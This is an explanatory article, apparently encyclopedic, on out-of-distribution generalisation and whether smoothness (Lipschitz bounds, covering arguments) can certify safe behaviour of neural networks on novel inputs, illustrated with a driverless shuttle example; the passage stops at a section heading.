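# Out-of-distribution generalisation and whether smooth interpolation can certify safe behaviour on novel inputs

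## What counts as a novel input, and what a certificate would have to show

Out-of-distribution generalisation is how a learned system behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. A learned system, such as a neural network, is a mathematical function. Training automatically adjusts the function's internal numbers until it gives suitable outputs on a set of examples, and developers then test it on a finite number of inputs. In use, it also receives inputs that resemble nothing in the training set or the tests, such as a driving system's first overturned lorry or a diagnostic model's first scan from a new make of machine. Nobody can test every input in advance, so any assurance about the untested ones has to come from an argument.

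One such argument appeals to smoothness. If a system's output changes only gradually as its input changes, and the system behaved safely wherever someone checked it, it should behave safely in between and nearby. Engineers reasoned this way long before machine learning. Parnas (1985) explained why this works for bridges and amplifiers in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a set of essays he wrote on resigning from a US missile-defence advisory panel. A system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. An engineer who keeps every component within its normal range can therefore rely on the mathematics to predict what happens between tests. Parnas thought software was fundamentally different. Programs have enormous numbers of discrete states and the functions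 that describe them are not continuous, so a good result at one input is weak evidence about nearby inputs.

Neural networks don't fit neatly into that division. They run as software, but most of them compute continuous functions, as amplifiers do. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee that a small change in input produces a "correspondingly small" change in output. A continuous function can be so steep that an invisible change to a photograph flips the answer, and trained networks often are that steep. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited steepness, traces the field back to the discovery of this problem.

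### Training data and departures from them

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which a system's training examples came. Suppose a traffic-light controller learned from counts of waiting cars, and 99% of the counts in training lay between 0 and 30 per lane. A count of 80 would be novel, or out-of-distribution, meaning improbable or impossible under the training distribution. A distribution shift occurs when the distribution of inputs or right answers differs between training and use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write this as an inequality between two joint distributions P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the right answer, or label.

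In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for each input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned to recognise chairs from photographs and is then given paintings, where the correct label for a chair is still "chair". At the traffic light, the average number of waiting cars might rise from 12 to 25, but 12 waiting cars would still need 20 seconds of green.

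Sometimes the right answer for the same input changes, which is called concept shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes how this happens at a junction. Once the pattern of arrivals changes, the same count of cars at a given moment can precede very different traffic over the next few minutes. Twelve cars might now need 35 seconds. The input is familiar, so inspecting it alone would not reveal the change. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) handles such cases by letting the label at a given input be random. Twelve cars might need 20 seconds on 70% of occasions and 35 on the rest, depending on something the sensors do not record. A concept shift is then a change in those percentages.

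A third possibility is that the input belongs to a new class, as when a network trained to read the ten digits receives a letter K. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines this semantic shift as the appearance of labels that were absent from training, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, concludes that the model should not make a prediction in such cases. All ten of the network's possible answers are wrong, however smoothly it moves between them. The survey also classes adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause an error, as covariate shifts, so a shift can be tiny and still do harm.

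All of these definitions use the training data as their reference point, but safety engineers often use a different one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the operating domain, the written list of conditions in which a system may run, and makes every safety claim conditional on it. The two boundaries can differ, since snow may be a permitted condition even if the training data contains none.

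### Interpolation, steepness and margin

"Interpolation" has two meanings that are easily confused. In the first, a model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, with zero training error. For example, a model trained on the pairs (2, 5) and (6, 9) interpolates if it returns exactly 5 at 2 and exactly 9 at 6. The second meaning concerns where a new input lies. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction at a point inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains all of them. With training inputs at 2 and 6, a prediction at 4 is interpolation and a prediction at 9 is extrapolation. A model that interpolates in the first sense can still be very wrong at 4. An input inside the hull can also be novel, as 5 is when the training inputs all fall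 between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10. Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than about 100 input dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull.

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on smoothness. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so a function f with constant L satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where d is the distance between them. If L is 0.5, moving the input by 2 moves the output by at most 1. The constant depends on the choice of distance, and for images that choice is far from obvious.

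The margin is the distance between an output and the value at which the decision, or its safety, would change. If the output is 3 and the threshold is 5, the margin is 2. With a Lipschitz constant L of 0.5, the input would have to move by at least 4 for the output to reach the threshold.

In a classifier, the scores for each class can be smooth, even though the decision itself jumps from "cat" to "dog". The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the margin is the gap between the top score and the runner-up. Brau and colleagues explain that dividing this margin by L, and by a constant that depends on how distance is measured, gives a certified radius around the input within which the decision provably does not change.

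They also point out that every feed-forward network of standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, unless it contains attention layers, which language models use to relate the words of a text to one another. A finite constant doesn't help much by itself, because nobody knows its value after ordinary training. The quick way to bound it is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, but this usually gives a figure so large that the radius shrinks to almost nothing.

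### Average case and worst case

A certificate is a computed proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, so it is a worst-case claim. Test results support average-case claims. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of inputs from some distribution makes about 1,000 errors per million inputs, whether those errors are scattered harmlessly or all involve stop signs at dusk. That average may change if the distribution changes, but a certificate still holds as long as the inputs stay in the set.

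The two kinds of claim can differ greatly. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance unless they are fairly large. A worst-case guarantee may therefore be stricter than necessary for a system that faces only accidental noise. For this reason, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a middle course in which the model must withstand most perturbations of an input instead of all of them. They report that this sacrifices less ordinary accuracy and takes much less computation than worst-case training. However, some bad inputs remain inside the region, where an adversary can find them or the system can encounter them by chance if it runs often enough.

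### Stability, correctness and safety

A proof that the output does not change shows that the model is stable, but not that it is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. To certify correctness, the system would need access to the right answer while running, and they judge that no current method comes close. As a compromise, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model is both right and stable within a chosen radius. They estimate it on labelled test examples, so it is an average over worst-case results, and it relies on the assumption that neighbouring inputs share the original input's label.

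Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how badly that assumption can fail. They took a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87%, meaning that for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1) could move the classifier off the right label. They then altered images within that limit until people read a different digit. The classifier agreed with the human readers on 12% of the images altered by hand, no better than chance, and on 60% of those altered by an algorithm. The certificate was still mathematically valid, because it guaranteed only that the classifier's answer would stay the same, and the alterations had changed the right answer.

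Hand alterations changed what people saw in 88% of attempts at an allowance of 0.4, but in only 26% at 0.3. The digits are a very simple test bed, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was then the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. The experiment therefore casts little doubt on small certified radii, but it does show that a larger radius isn't automatically safer.

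Safety is a further property, meaning that the output causes no unacceptable harm. In his slides *Safety, Dependability, Fault Tolerance And Verification*, Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, summarised the regulator's view as a system "doesn't have to be correct, it has to be safe". He observed that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software, because whole systems interact with the world and can do damage. A car that misreads a 50 sign as 30 is wrong but safe on most roads, while a language model that supplies an accurate recipe for a nerve agent is correct but unsafe. A certificate of safety therefore needs a formal specification of which inputs it covers and what the outputs must satisfy, and somebody has to define in it what counts as unacceptable harm.

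### The argument in four premises

With these terms the smoothness argument can be stated exactly. It needs four premises:

1. The system's output changes slowly with its input.
2. What counts as safe output also changes slowly with the input.
3. Every new input lies close to a checked one, in a distance that tracks what matters for safety.
4. The system was safe at the checked inputs, with margin to spare.

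A driverless shuttle might have a controller that sets its speed from a single input, the distance to an obstacle ahead. The safe limit, in metres per second, is half the distance in metres, so a shuttle that obeys it is always at least two seconds from a collision. The limit changes by 0.5 m/s per metre, and the engineers have established that the controller's speed never changes by more than 0.4 m/s per metre. They check the controller every 2 m from 2 m to 20 m and find that its speed rises evenly from 0 to 7.2 m/s. The smallest margin in these ten checks is 1 m/s, at 2 m, where the limit is 1 m/s and the shuttle stands still.

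Now consider an unchecked distance that is r metres from a checked one. Over r metres the speed can rise by at most 0.4r, and the limit can fall by at most 0.5r, so the margin shrinks by at most 0.9r. The checks are 2 m apart, which means that r is never more than 1 and the loss never more than 0.9 m/s. The margin was at least 1. The shuttle is therefore safe at every distance between 2 m and 20 m, an infinite set, on the strength of ten tests and two bounds on steepness. In general, with L for the steepness of the system, K for that of the safe limit and m for the smallest margin, the conclusion follows whenever

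(L + K) · r ≤ m.

Without the first premise, a fault could make the controller output 5 m/s between 6.9 m and 7.1 m, where the limit is about 3.5 m/s. The checks at 6 m and 8 m would still return safe speeds of 1.6 and 2.4 m/s. One misplaced branch in an ordinary program can produce a spike like this, which is what worried Parnas.

Without the second, the proof can fail even if the controller is flawless. For example, the obstacle could be a barrier with a pedestrian crossing centred 13 m in front of it and a speed limit of 1 m/s within half a metre of that centre. The checks at 12 m and 14 m pass, but at 13 m the shuttle is travelling at 4.4 m/s. Smoothness makes the limit harder to obey, because a controller that can change speed by only 0.4 m/s per metre would have to be going no faster than 1.2 m/s at both 12 m and 14 m. When the safe limit changes abruptly, a very smooth system must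 either be overcautious on all sides of the change or break the limit.

The third premise can fail in two ways. First, an obstacle at 30 m is too far from the nearest check. The margin at 20 m was 2.8 m/s, and it could shrink by as much as 9 m/s over the next ten metres. The shuttle may well be safe there, but the proof does not establish it. The second case, a wet road, is more troublesome. If wetness halves the safe speed, then at a reading of 10 m the controller's 3.2 m/s is under the dry limit of 5 m/s but over the wet limit of 2.5 m/s. The reading is identical to a checked one, so r is zero, and no number of extra checks on dry tarmac would help. This is a concept shift, in which the right answer changes while the input stays the same. If the engineers add road wetness as a second input, the wet road becomes a failure of the first kind, because every wet road is now far from every check.

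A faster controller that passed every check by only 0.1 m/s would illustrate the fourth. Each check would cover only the inputs within about 11 cm of it, so covering the same 18 m would take around eighty checks instead of ten. Eighty checks are practical on a line, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

The premises about steepness and margin concern the system, and engineers can measure these properties or design for them. Premises 2 and 3 depend on the task, and the evidence on them for images is mixed. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured four image datasets and found that images of different classes are much further apart than the size of the perturbations typically used in attacks. A smooth function therefore exists that, after rounding to the nearest class, is both accurate and stable on such data. Yet Tramèr and colleagues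 found digits of different classes close enough for such perturbations to turn one into another. The results are compatible because the first concerns images in the datasets, while the second concerns images that people can read but no one had collected. The empty space between classes is a feature of the training distribution, and novel inputs may fall in it.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved a result that applies to the distance in premise 3. A distance is aligned with a task if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the whole task, because anyone who had one could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example. This gives strong reason to doubt that we can find a general-purpose measure of similarity, but the smoothness argument requires less. It requires safe behaviour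 to change slowly only within the radius r of each checked input, as half the distance in metres does for the shuttle on a dry road. Somebody has to know that r is small enough for this. In the shuttle's case, that knowledge came from the two-second rule and the assumption that the road was dry, not from the ten test results.

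## How trained networks behave between and beyond their training points

Fitting the training data does not by itself limit what a function does elsewhere. *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation* (de Oliveira, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a function can fit any finite set of examples perfectly and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. The construction adds an invented example very close to a real one but with a very different answer. Some function passes through the invented example and all the real ones, so it fits the original set perfectly while changing steeply between those two points. A network's behaviour between its training examples therefore depends on which of the many fitting functions training arrives at.

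### Exact fits that still predict well

Statisticians long regarded an exact fit to the training data as a bad sign. A model with too few parameters (adjustable numbers) misses the pattern in the data, and a model with too many fits random noise in the sample. As parameters are added, error on new data should therefore fall and then rise, in a U shape.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the test error can then fall a second time. They trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model computed a set of fixed, random features of an image, and training chose only the weight of each feature. As they added features, the test error first fell and then rose, in the expected U shape. It peaked at 10,000 features, one per image, where the models could first fit every training image exactly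 but were useless on new ones. This point is called the interpolation threshold. With still more features, the error dropped again and ended below the lowest point of the U, a pattern known as double descent. Small neural networks trained on 4,000 digits behaved similarly, with a threshold at 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of an image and a possible digit.

Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by the size of the weights. At the threshold, essentially one set of weights fits the data, however extreme it is. Beyond the threshold many sets fit, and their procedure picked the one with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a model outputs the weighted sum of two features, both equal to 1 at the only training input, where the right answer is 2. Weights of 1 and 1 fit exactly, with a norm of about 1.4, and so do weights of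 101 and −99, with a norm of about 141. At a new input where the first feature has risen to 1.1, the small weights give 2.1 and the large ones give 12.1. The output of such a model can change by at most the norm of the weights times the size of the change in the features.

Adding features cannot raise the smallest norm that fits the data, because every earlier solution remains available with zero weight on the new features. In an illustration, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten data points with 40 features and then with 4,000. The norm required, scaled for the number of features, fell from about 695 to 159, and the second curve was visibly smoother.

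The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. In linear regression, it finds the smallest-norm solution when the weights start at zero, even though nothing explicitly requires a small norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) describes this as a well-known property. In the two-feature example, the features are equal, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and both rise from 0 and stop at 1. For deep networks, a tendency of this kind was still a conjecture when Belkin and colleagues wrote.

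Other models behave this way too, not just neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gets similar behaviour from a polynomial of order 150 by penalising its higher-order terms more heavily. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. Wilson's approach is to combine a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions.

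Double descent may also matter less in practice than its fame suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar's *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the peak is no longer expected once developers discourage large weights or stop training early, as they usually do. It adds that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the second descent does not mean a bigger model is always better. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) summarises earlier experiments showing that the peak is largest when the training labels contain errors.

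A model that fits every example also fits the wrong ones. Sometimes this does little damage, which is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the smallest-norm fit to noisy data is nearly as accurate as possible. The number of directions in parameter space that hardly matter for prediction must be much larger than the number of examples. The fit can then spread the noise thinly over those directions, where it barely affects a typical new prediction. Without enough of them, overfitting may be "tempered", with predictions roughly right but clearly worse, or "catastrophic", with predictions wrong almost everywhere except at the training points. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes these cases and places the catastrophic one at the peak of double descent.

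"Benign" refers here to average error on inputs from the training distribution, not to smoothness. Suppose two examples lie 0.1 apart and the right answer for both is 0, but one is mislabelled as 1. Any function that fits both must rise by 1 over a distance of 0.1, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 10. If the damage is confined to a narrow spike around the mislabelled example, the average error is small, but a narrower spike has steeper sides, so the average can improve while the worst case gets worse. The survey *Fit without fear* (2021) observes that small-norm fits can predict well even where the norm has no clear interpretation as smoothness. De Oliveira and colleagues note that deep networks that do well on average can have very large Lipschitz constants, and that a fit with a small one seems to need many more parameters. A network's success on test data therefore doesn't establish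 the first premise of the smoothness argument, that the output changes slowly.

### Why new inputs rarely lie in between

Smoothness would be most reassuring for inputs that lie between the training examples, but in high dimensions almost no input does. Balestriero and colleagues base this claim partly on a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the convex hull of N earlier points whenever

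N < 2^(d/2) / d.

The formula gives about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions and roughly 10^115 for a small 784-pixel greyscale image of a digit, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The volume of a high-dimensional shape is concentrated near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. The part of a ball within nine-tenths of its radius holds 81% of the area in two dimensions, but only 0.9^100 of the volume, or about 0.003%, in 100 dimensions. Nearly every point is therefore close to the surface, and there are so many directions that few other points lie in a similar direction. A point that is more extreme than every training example in even one direction is outside the convex hull of the training examples.

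Balestriero and colleagues also measured real images, which are not spread evenly through a ball. They passed three image collections through a trained network and kept a random selection of its 512 internal features. With 10 features, 90% to 95% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 21% to 52% did, and with 30, 0% to 14%. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that classifying images requires extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space, although it calls the extent "significant yet limited".

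A common reply is that new inputs should be judged by whether they fall between examples along a surface that the data lie close to, rather than by the hull. Photographs of a face, for example, may contain a million pixels, but they vary mainly with a few factors such as pose and lighting, so they lie near a curved surface of low dimension, or manifold. The blog post *Trying to Make Sense of Neural Network Generalization* sets out this argument and quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who added in 2021 that the examples must cover the surface densely for this to work without further assumptions.

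Balestriero and colleagues tested low-dimensional data by simulating points on a one-dimensional curve that wound through many dimensions. New points on the curve still fell outside the convex hull of the training points. The number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the curve.

Both sides can be right. Suppose 100 training points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. A new point on the circle, halfway between two neighbours, lies outside their convex hull by only about 0.0005, and the nearest training point is about 0.03 away. The centre of the circle is inside the hull but is 1 away from every training point. The smoothness argument depends on the distance to the nearest checked point, so the centre is a harder case for it than the new point on the circle.

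In high dimensions, new inputs almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training data. This does not refute the argument that smooth interpolation can certify safety, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will perform. But the argument cannot rely on new inputs being surrounded by checked ones, only on their being close to checked ones. If the data lie near a lower-dimensional surface, this helps with closeness as long as the examples cover the surface densely and new inputs stay on it. A picture taken through a cracked camera lens might fall off the surface.

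### Straight lines and rising confidence

Much of the theory about behaviour far from the training data concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the output changes linearly with the input.

These networks eventually continue in straight lines, but it matters how soon. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and compared their predictions outside the training range with straight lines leading away from the origin. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation, so the networks straightened out almost as soon as the data ended. They proved that the slope approaches a fixed value, with an error that shrinks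 in inverse proportion to distance, for a two-layer network with infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Deeper, finite networks behaved the same way in their experiments.

A smooth network can still be dangerously wrong beyond its training data. For example, a car that slows by 5 m/s every second needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. At 20 m/s that is 40 m, and each extra metre per second adds about 4 m. If a network learned this curve perfectly up to 20 m/s and then continued in a straight line at that slope, it would predict 120 m at 40 m/s. The true distance is 160 m because the curve keeps getting steeper.

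Extrapolating in straight lines gives the correct answer when the target is itself linear, but Xu and colleagues found that the training data must also cover every direction. Errors were much larger if one input had been constant during training, or if some inputs had always been positive. They suggest that this is one reason accidental associations do harm. If every camel in the training images stands in a desert, the network has no examples of camels elsewhere, and its extrapolation to a camel in a field may be wrong.

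Networks can extrapolate other shapes correctly if designers build those shapes in. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated a quadratic function well, although a four-layer one did not. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about graph neural networks, which compute over the nodes and links of a network such as a road map. These can handle larger maps than they trained on if designers build in the task's non-linear step, such as taking the minimum to find the shortest route. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that some functions of many variables can be extrapolated with bounded error, but one of its main results requires knowing beforehand how strongly the function depends on each variable. In all these cases, the assurance about behaviour beyond the training data comes from knowledge of the task.

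For a classifier, straight lines have an odd consequence. A classifier computes a score for each class and normally turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The probability of the leading class, its confidence, is then

1 / (1 + e^(−g₁) + e^(−g₂) + …),

where each g is the lead over one of the other classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray from the origin.

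The proof multiplies all of an input's numbers by a growing factor α. There are finitely many regions, and a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it, because the regions are convex. The input therefore eventually stays in a single region, where every score is a slope times α plus a constant. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, the leading class's margin over each of the others grows in proportion to α. Each term e^(−g) then shrinks to zero, and the confidence goes to 1. With two classes whose slopes are 3 and 2 and no constants, the confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

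Hein and colleagues checked this by brightening images of random noise. A network trained on handwritten digits reached 99.9% confidence at a median brightening factor of 1.5, while networks trained on colour photographs reached that level at factors of about 8 to 28. Most of the brightened inputs exceeded the maximum pixel brightness, so they were not valid images. When the researchers forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the networks' confidence was still above 95% for more than 98% of these images.

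### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, predictions tend to drift towards a single value, which is often close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. For example, a classifier trained on ten equally common classes drifts towards giving each a probability of 10%, and a network trained to predict a number by minimising squared error drifts towards the average of its training answers.

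In one study, researchers trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on blurred pictures, sketches instead of photographs, skin images from other countries and reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a separate, simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily this model told the two apart, the closer the networks' predictions were to a constant. The pattern held for three kinds of training objective. The largest networks, ResNet50 and DistilBERT, have only tens of millions of parameters, so applying the finding to today's large models is a guess.

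Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training makes the weights sensitive mainly to a small set of patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced almost exactly the best constant guess.

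This is consistent with the theorem about rising confidence, because an input can be far from the data in different ways. Hein and colleagues keep the input's pattern and increase its size without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly change the pattern while the size stays within a normal range, and their theory assumes a maximum size. Suppose an unfamiliar picture matches the learned patterns so poorly that the slopes from the earlier example fall from 3 and 2 to 0.03 and 0.02. At normal size, the network's confidence is about 50%, which is the constant guess for two equally common classes. Multiplying the picture by 1,000 raises the same network's confidence to 99.995%.

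This suggests that drift is more relevant for cameras, whose pixels have a maximum brightness, and that runaway confidence is a greater worry for raw measurements with no upper limit. Neither account fits language models well. Their inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed list, which cannot be multiplied by 1,000, and their attention layers are not piecewise linear, so the theorem does not cover them.

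Even within a limited range, predictions do not always drift toward the constant, as the brightened noise images showed. Kang and colleagues also found that digits they had altered to fool a classifier produced stronger internal signals than the originals and moved its predictions further from the constant. In another exception, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs predicted higher ages when speckled noise was added, although its predictions drifted as expected when the pictures were blurred. They suspect that the network had learned to read uneven skin texture as wrinkles. An input can evidently be very unlike the training data and still contain something the network has learned to respond to strongly.

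Even when a network's output drifts towards a constant, that constant may be unsafe. If the driverless shuttle from the previous section steered by camera and learned from speeds spread evenly between 0 and 7.2 m/s, its speed in a scene unlike any in its training data would tend towards the average, 3.6 m/s. Since the safe limit in m/s is half the distance to the obstacle in metres, that speed is too fast whenever the obstacle is less than 7.2 m away.

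Kang and colleagues show that developers can sometimes choose a better constant for a network's predictions to drift towards on unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so a network whose predictions have drifted to the constant abstains. On four image datasets, these networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, and earned increasingly more reward than ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained.

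## Proving a region safe from finitely many checked points

If engineers have a limit on how steeply a network's output can change, a finite number of checks can prove a region of infinitely many points safe, as ten checks did for the driverless shuttle. Good average test results do not provide this limit, so it has to come from another source. The same proof works in any number of dimensions, but the number of checks can become enormous.

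### The covering argument

Let s(x) be a safety score for the input x, with zero or more meaning safe. For the shuttle, the score is the safe speed limit minus the actual speed. Suppose that s has Lipschitz constant L, that it is at least m at every checked point, and that every input in the region lies within a distance r of a checked point. Take any input x and its nearest checked point c. Between them the score can fall by at most L times the distance, so

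s(x) ≥ s(c) − L · d(x, c) ≥ m − L · r.

The whole region is therefore safe whenever L · r ≤ m. The shuttle met this condition with L = 0.9 m/s per metre, r = 1 m and m = 1 m/s. Strictly, only the score has to change slowly, so the system's output and the safe limit could both jump as long as the gap between them did not.

The checks and L also limit the score from above. Taking the maximum and minimum over all checked points c gives two envelopes:

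lower(x) = max [ s(c) − L · d(x, c) ]

upper(x) = min [ s(c) + L · d(x, c) ]

The true score lies between the two envelopes. Each envelope passes through every checked value and has a Lipschitz constant no larger than L, a result called the McShane–Whitney extension (1934). Either envelope could be the true score, so nobody can prove tighter bounds from the same checks and L without another assumption.

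The shuttle's margins at 2 m and 4 m are 1 and 1.2 m/s. Between those checks, the lower envelope dips to 0.2 m/s and the upper one rises to 2.0 m/s. At 3 m, the margin could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9 m/s. The engineers can narrow this range by also using the fact that the safe limit is exactly half the distance, which leaves only the speed uncertain. The speed was 0 at 2 m and 0.8 m/s at 4 m. If the controller can change it by at most 0.4 m/s per metre, it must rise linearly between those points. At 3 m, the speed is therefore 0.4 m/s and the limit is 1.5 m/s, so the margin is exactly 1.1 m/s.

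### How many checks it takes

Suppose an input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one of the numbers (the maximum norm). With L = 1 and m = 0.1, each check covers the cube of points within 0.1 of it, which has sides of 0.2. Five checks per axis, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, cover the region. That makes 25 checks in two dimensions and about 9.8 million in ten. Small colour images, with 32 × 32 pixels and three brightness values per pixel, have 3,072 dimensions and require 5^3,072 checks, or about 10^2,147. No other arrangement needs fewer checks, because each cube fills only 0.2^d of the volume.

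For images, L = 1 is already a demanding assumption, since it means that turning a completely black picture white changes the score by at most 1. Raising the margin to m = 0.25 reduces the checks to two per axis, but the total is still 2^3,072, or about 10^925. The count stops growing with the dimension only when m reaches 0.5, because a single check in the centre then covers the whole cube.

The exponent is the number of dimensions the checks have to cover, so the argument is practical mainly for problems with few dimensions, or where someone can find a low-dimensional region containing every input that matters.

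### Why tests cannot supply the steepness bound

For any two checked points, the change in score divided by the distance between them is a lower bound on L. Checks can therefore show that L is large, but not that it is small, because the score could spike between checked points.

Estimating L, the controller's steepness, from the checks makes the proof circular. If a program fault makes the shuttle's speed jump between two checks, the jump does not show up in the checks or in any estimate based on them. The estimate is still 0.4 m/s per metre, and a region containing the fault wrongly passes as safe under the covering argument. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor would not fix this, since the jump is steeper than any multiple of 0.4.

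Knowing that the function is a neural network does not remove the problem. In *A Different Perspective on Out-of-Sample Generalization*, Winckelman and Foucart (2026) proved that for any finite set of data points and any other input, two small ReLU networks can agree at every data point and still differ at that input. If the input lies outside the convex hull of the data, the networks can differ by a single unit that is zero throughout the hull and rises beyond it. They also showed that a modest cap on the size of the weights does not rule this out. For networks with one input variable, they found constraints on the weights under which the error at the data points controls the error everywhere, but the case of many input variables remains open.

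L therefore has to come from something other than the checks. For a network, engineers can compute an upper bound on L from the weights, or build the network so that L is known. A physical quantity, such as a patient's comfort under a treatment, has no weights to inspect. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that a domain expert can at least judge a bound on L, because it is simply a limit on how fast the quantity can change. They reject estimating L by experiment when no unsafe trial is acceptable, because the trials used for the estimate would already have to be safe.

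Opinions differ on how often experts can supply a useful value of L. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) treats L as known in many cases, even when the safety constraint is not. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), the worst-case value that one can justify beforehand is typically so large that a method using it cannot extend the safe region. The proof remains valid when L is too large, but not when it is too small.

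### When the safe action jumps

Some tasks require an abrupt change of action between nearby states. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a car approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road. The car should pass the obstacle on whichever side of centre it starts. A continuous controller that steers left from one start and right from another must steer straight ahead from some start in between, and from that start the car hits the obstacle.

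A general version of this has been proved. It applies when the starting positions form a closed loop around an obstacle and the goal region can shrink to a point without touching that obstacle. Under a continuous controller, the cars that set out from the loop still form an unbroken loop at every later moment. That loop cannot end up inside the goal without crossing the obstacle, so at least one car collides or fails to arrive. No training method can prevent this as long as the controller stays continuous.

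A continuous controller that appeared safe when Zou and colleagues simulated it from random starting positions still caused collisions from starts in a band less than a centimetre wide. If such a band were 5 mm wide on a 4 m road, 500 random tests would have about a 53% chance of missing it. The same problem occurred with a warehouse robot travelling at 0.3 m/s, which avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the centre. A second controller weighs several candidate actions and takes the one with the highest weight, so it can switch abruptly between them. With this controller, the robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried.

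With a correct L, the covering argument would not wrongly certify the continuous controller. Suppose the clearance from the obstacle falls from 30 cm to zero when the starting position moves 1 cm. L is then at least 30, so a check that finds 30 cm of clearance covers at most 1 cm on either side. The abrupt controller may be easier to certify. Its steering jumps at the centre line, but in a symmetrical scene the clearance is the same on both sides, so a safety score based on clearance hardly changes across the line.

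Engineers often just assume that the right answer changes gradually. In *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds*, Dong, Papalia and colleagues (2025) predict how risky a patch of rough ground is for a vehicle approaching from each direction. They build the prediction from a few sine and cosine waves of the approach angle, which limits how fast its underlying values can change with that angle. In simulation, the vehicle crossed a 40 m boulder field in 91% of attempts, compared with 73% for the baseline. This is good evidence that smoothness helps on average. But the limit applies to the model, not the ground, so the assumption would fail for a rock that punctures a tyre from only a narrow range of angles.

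### Extending a safe region by trial

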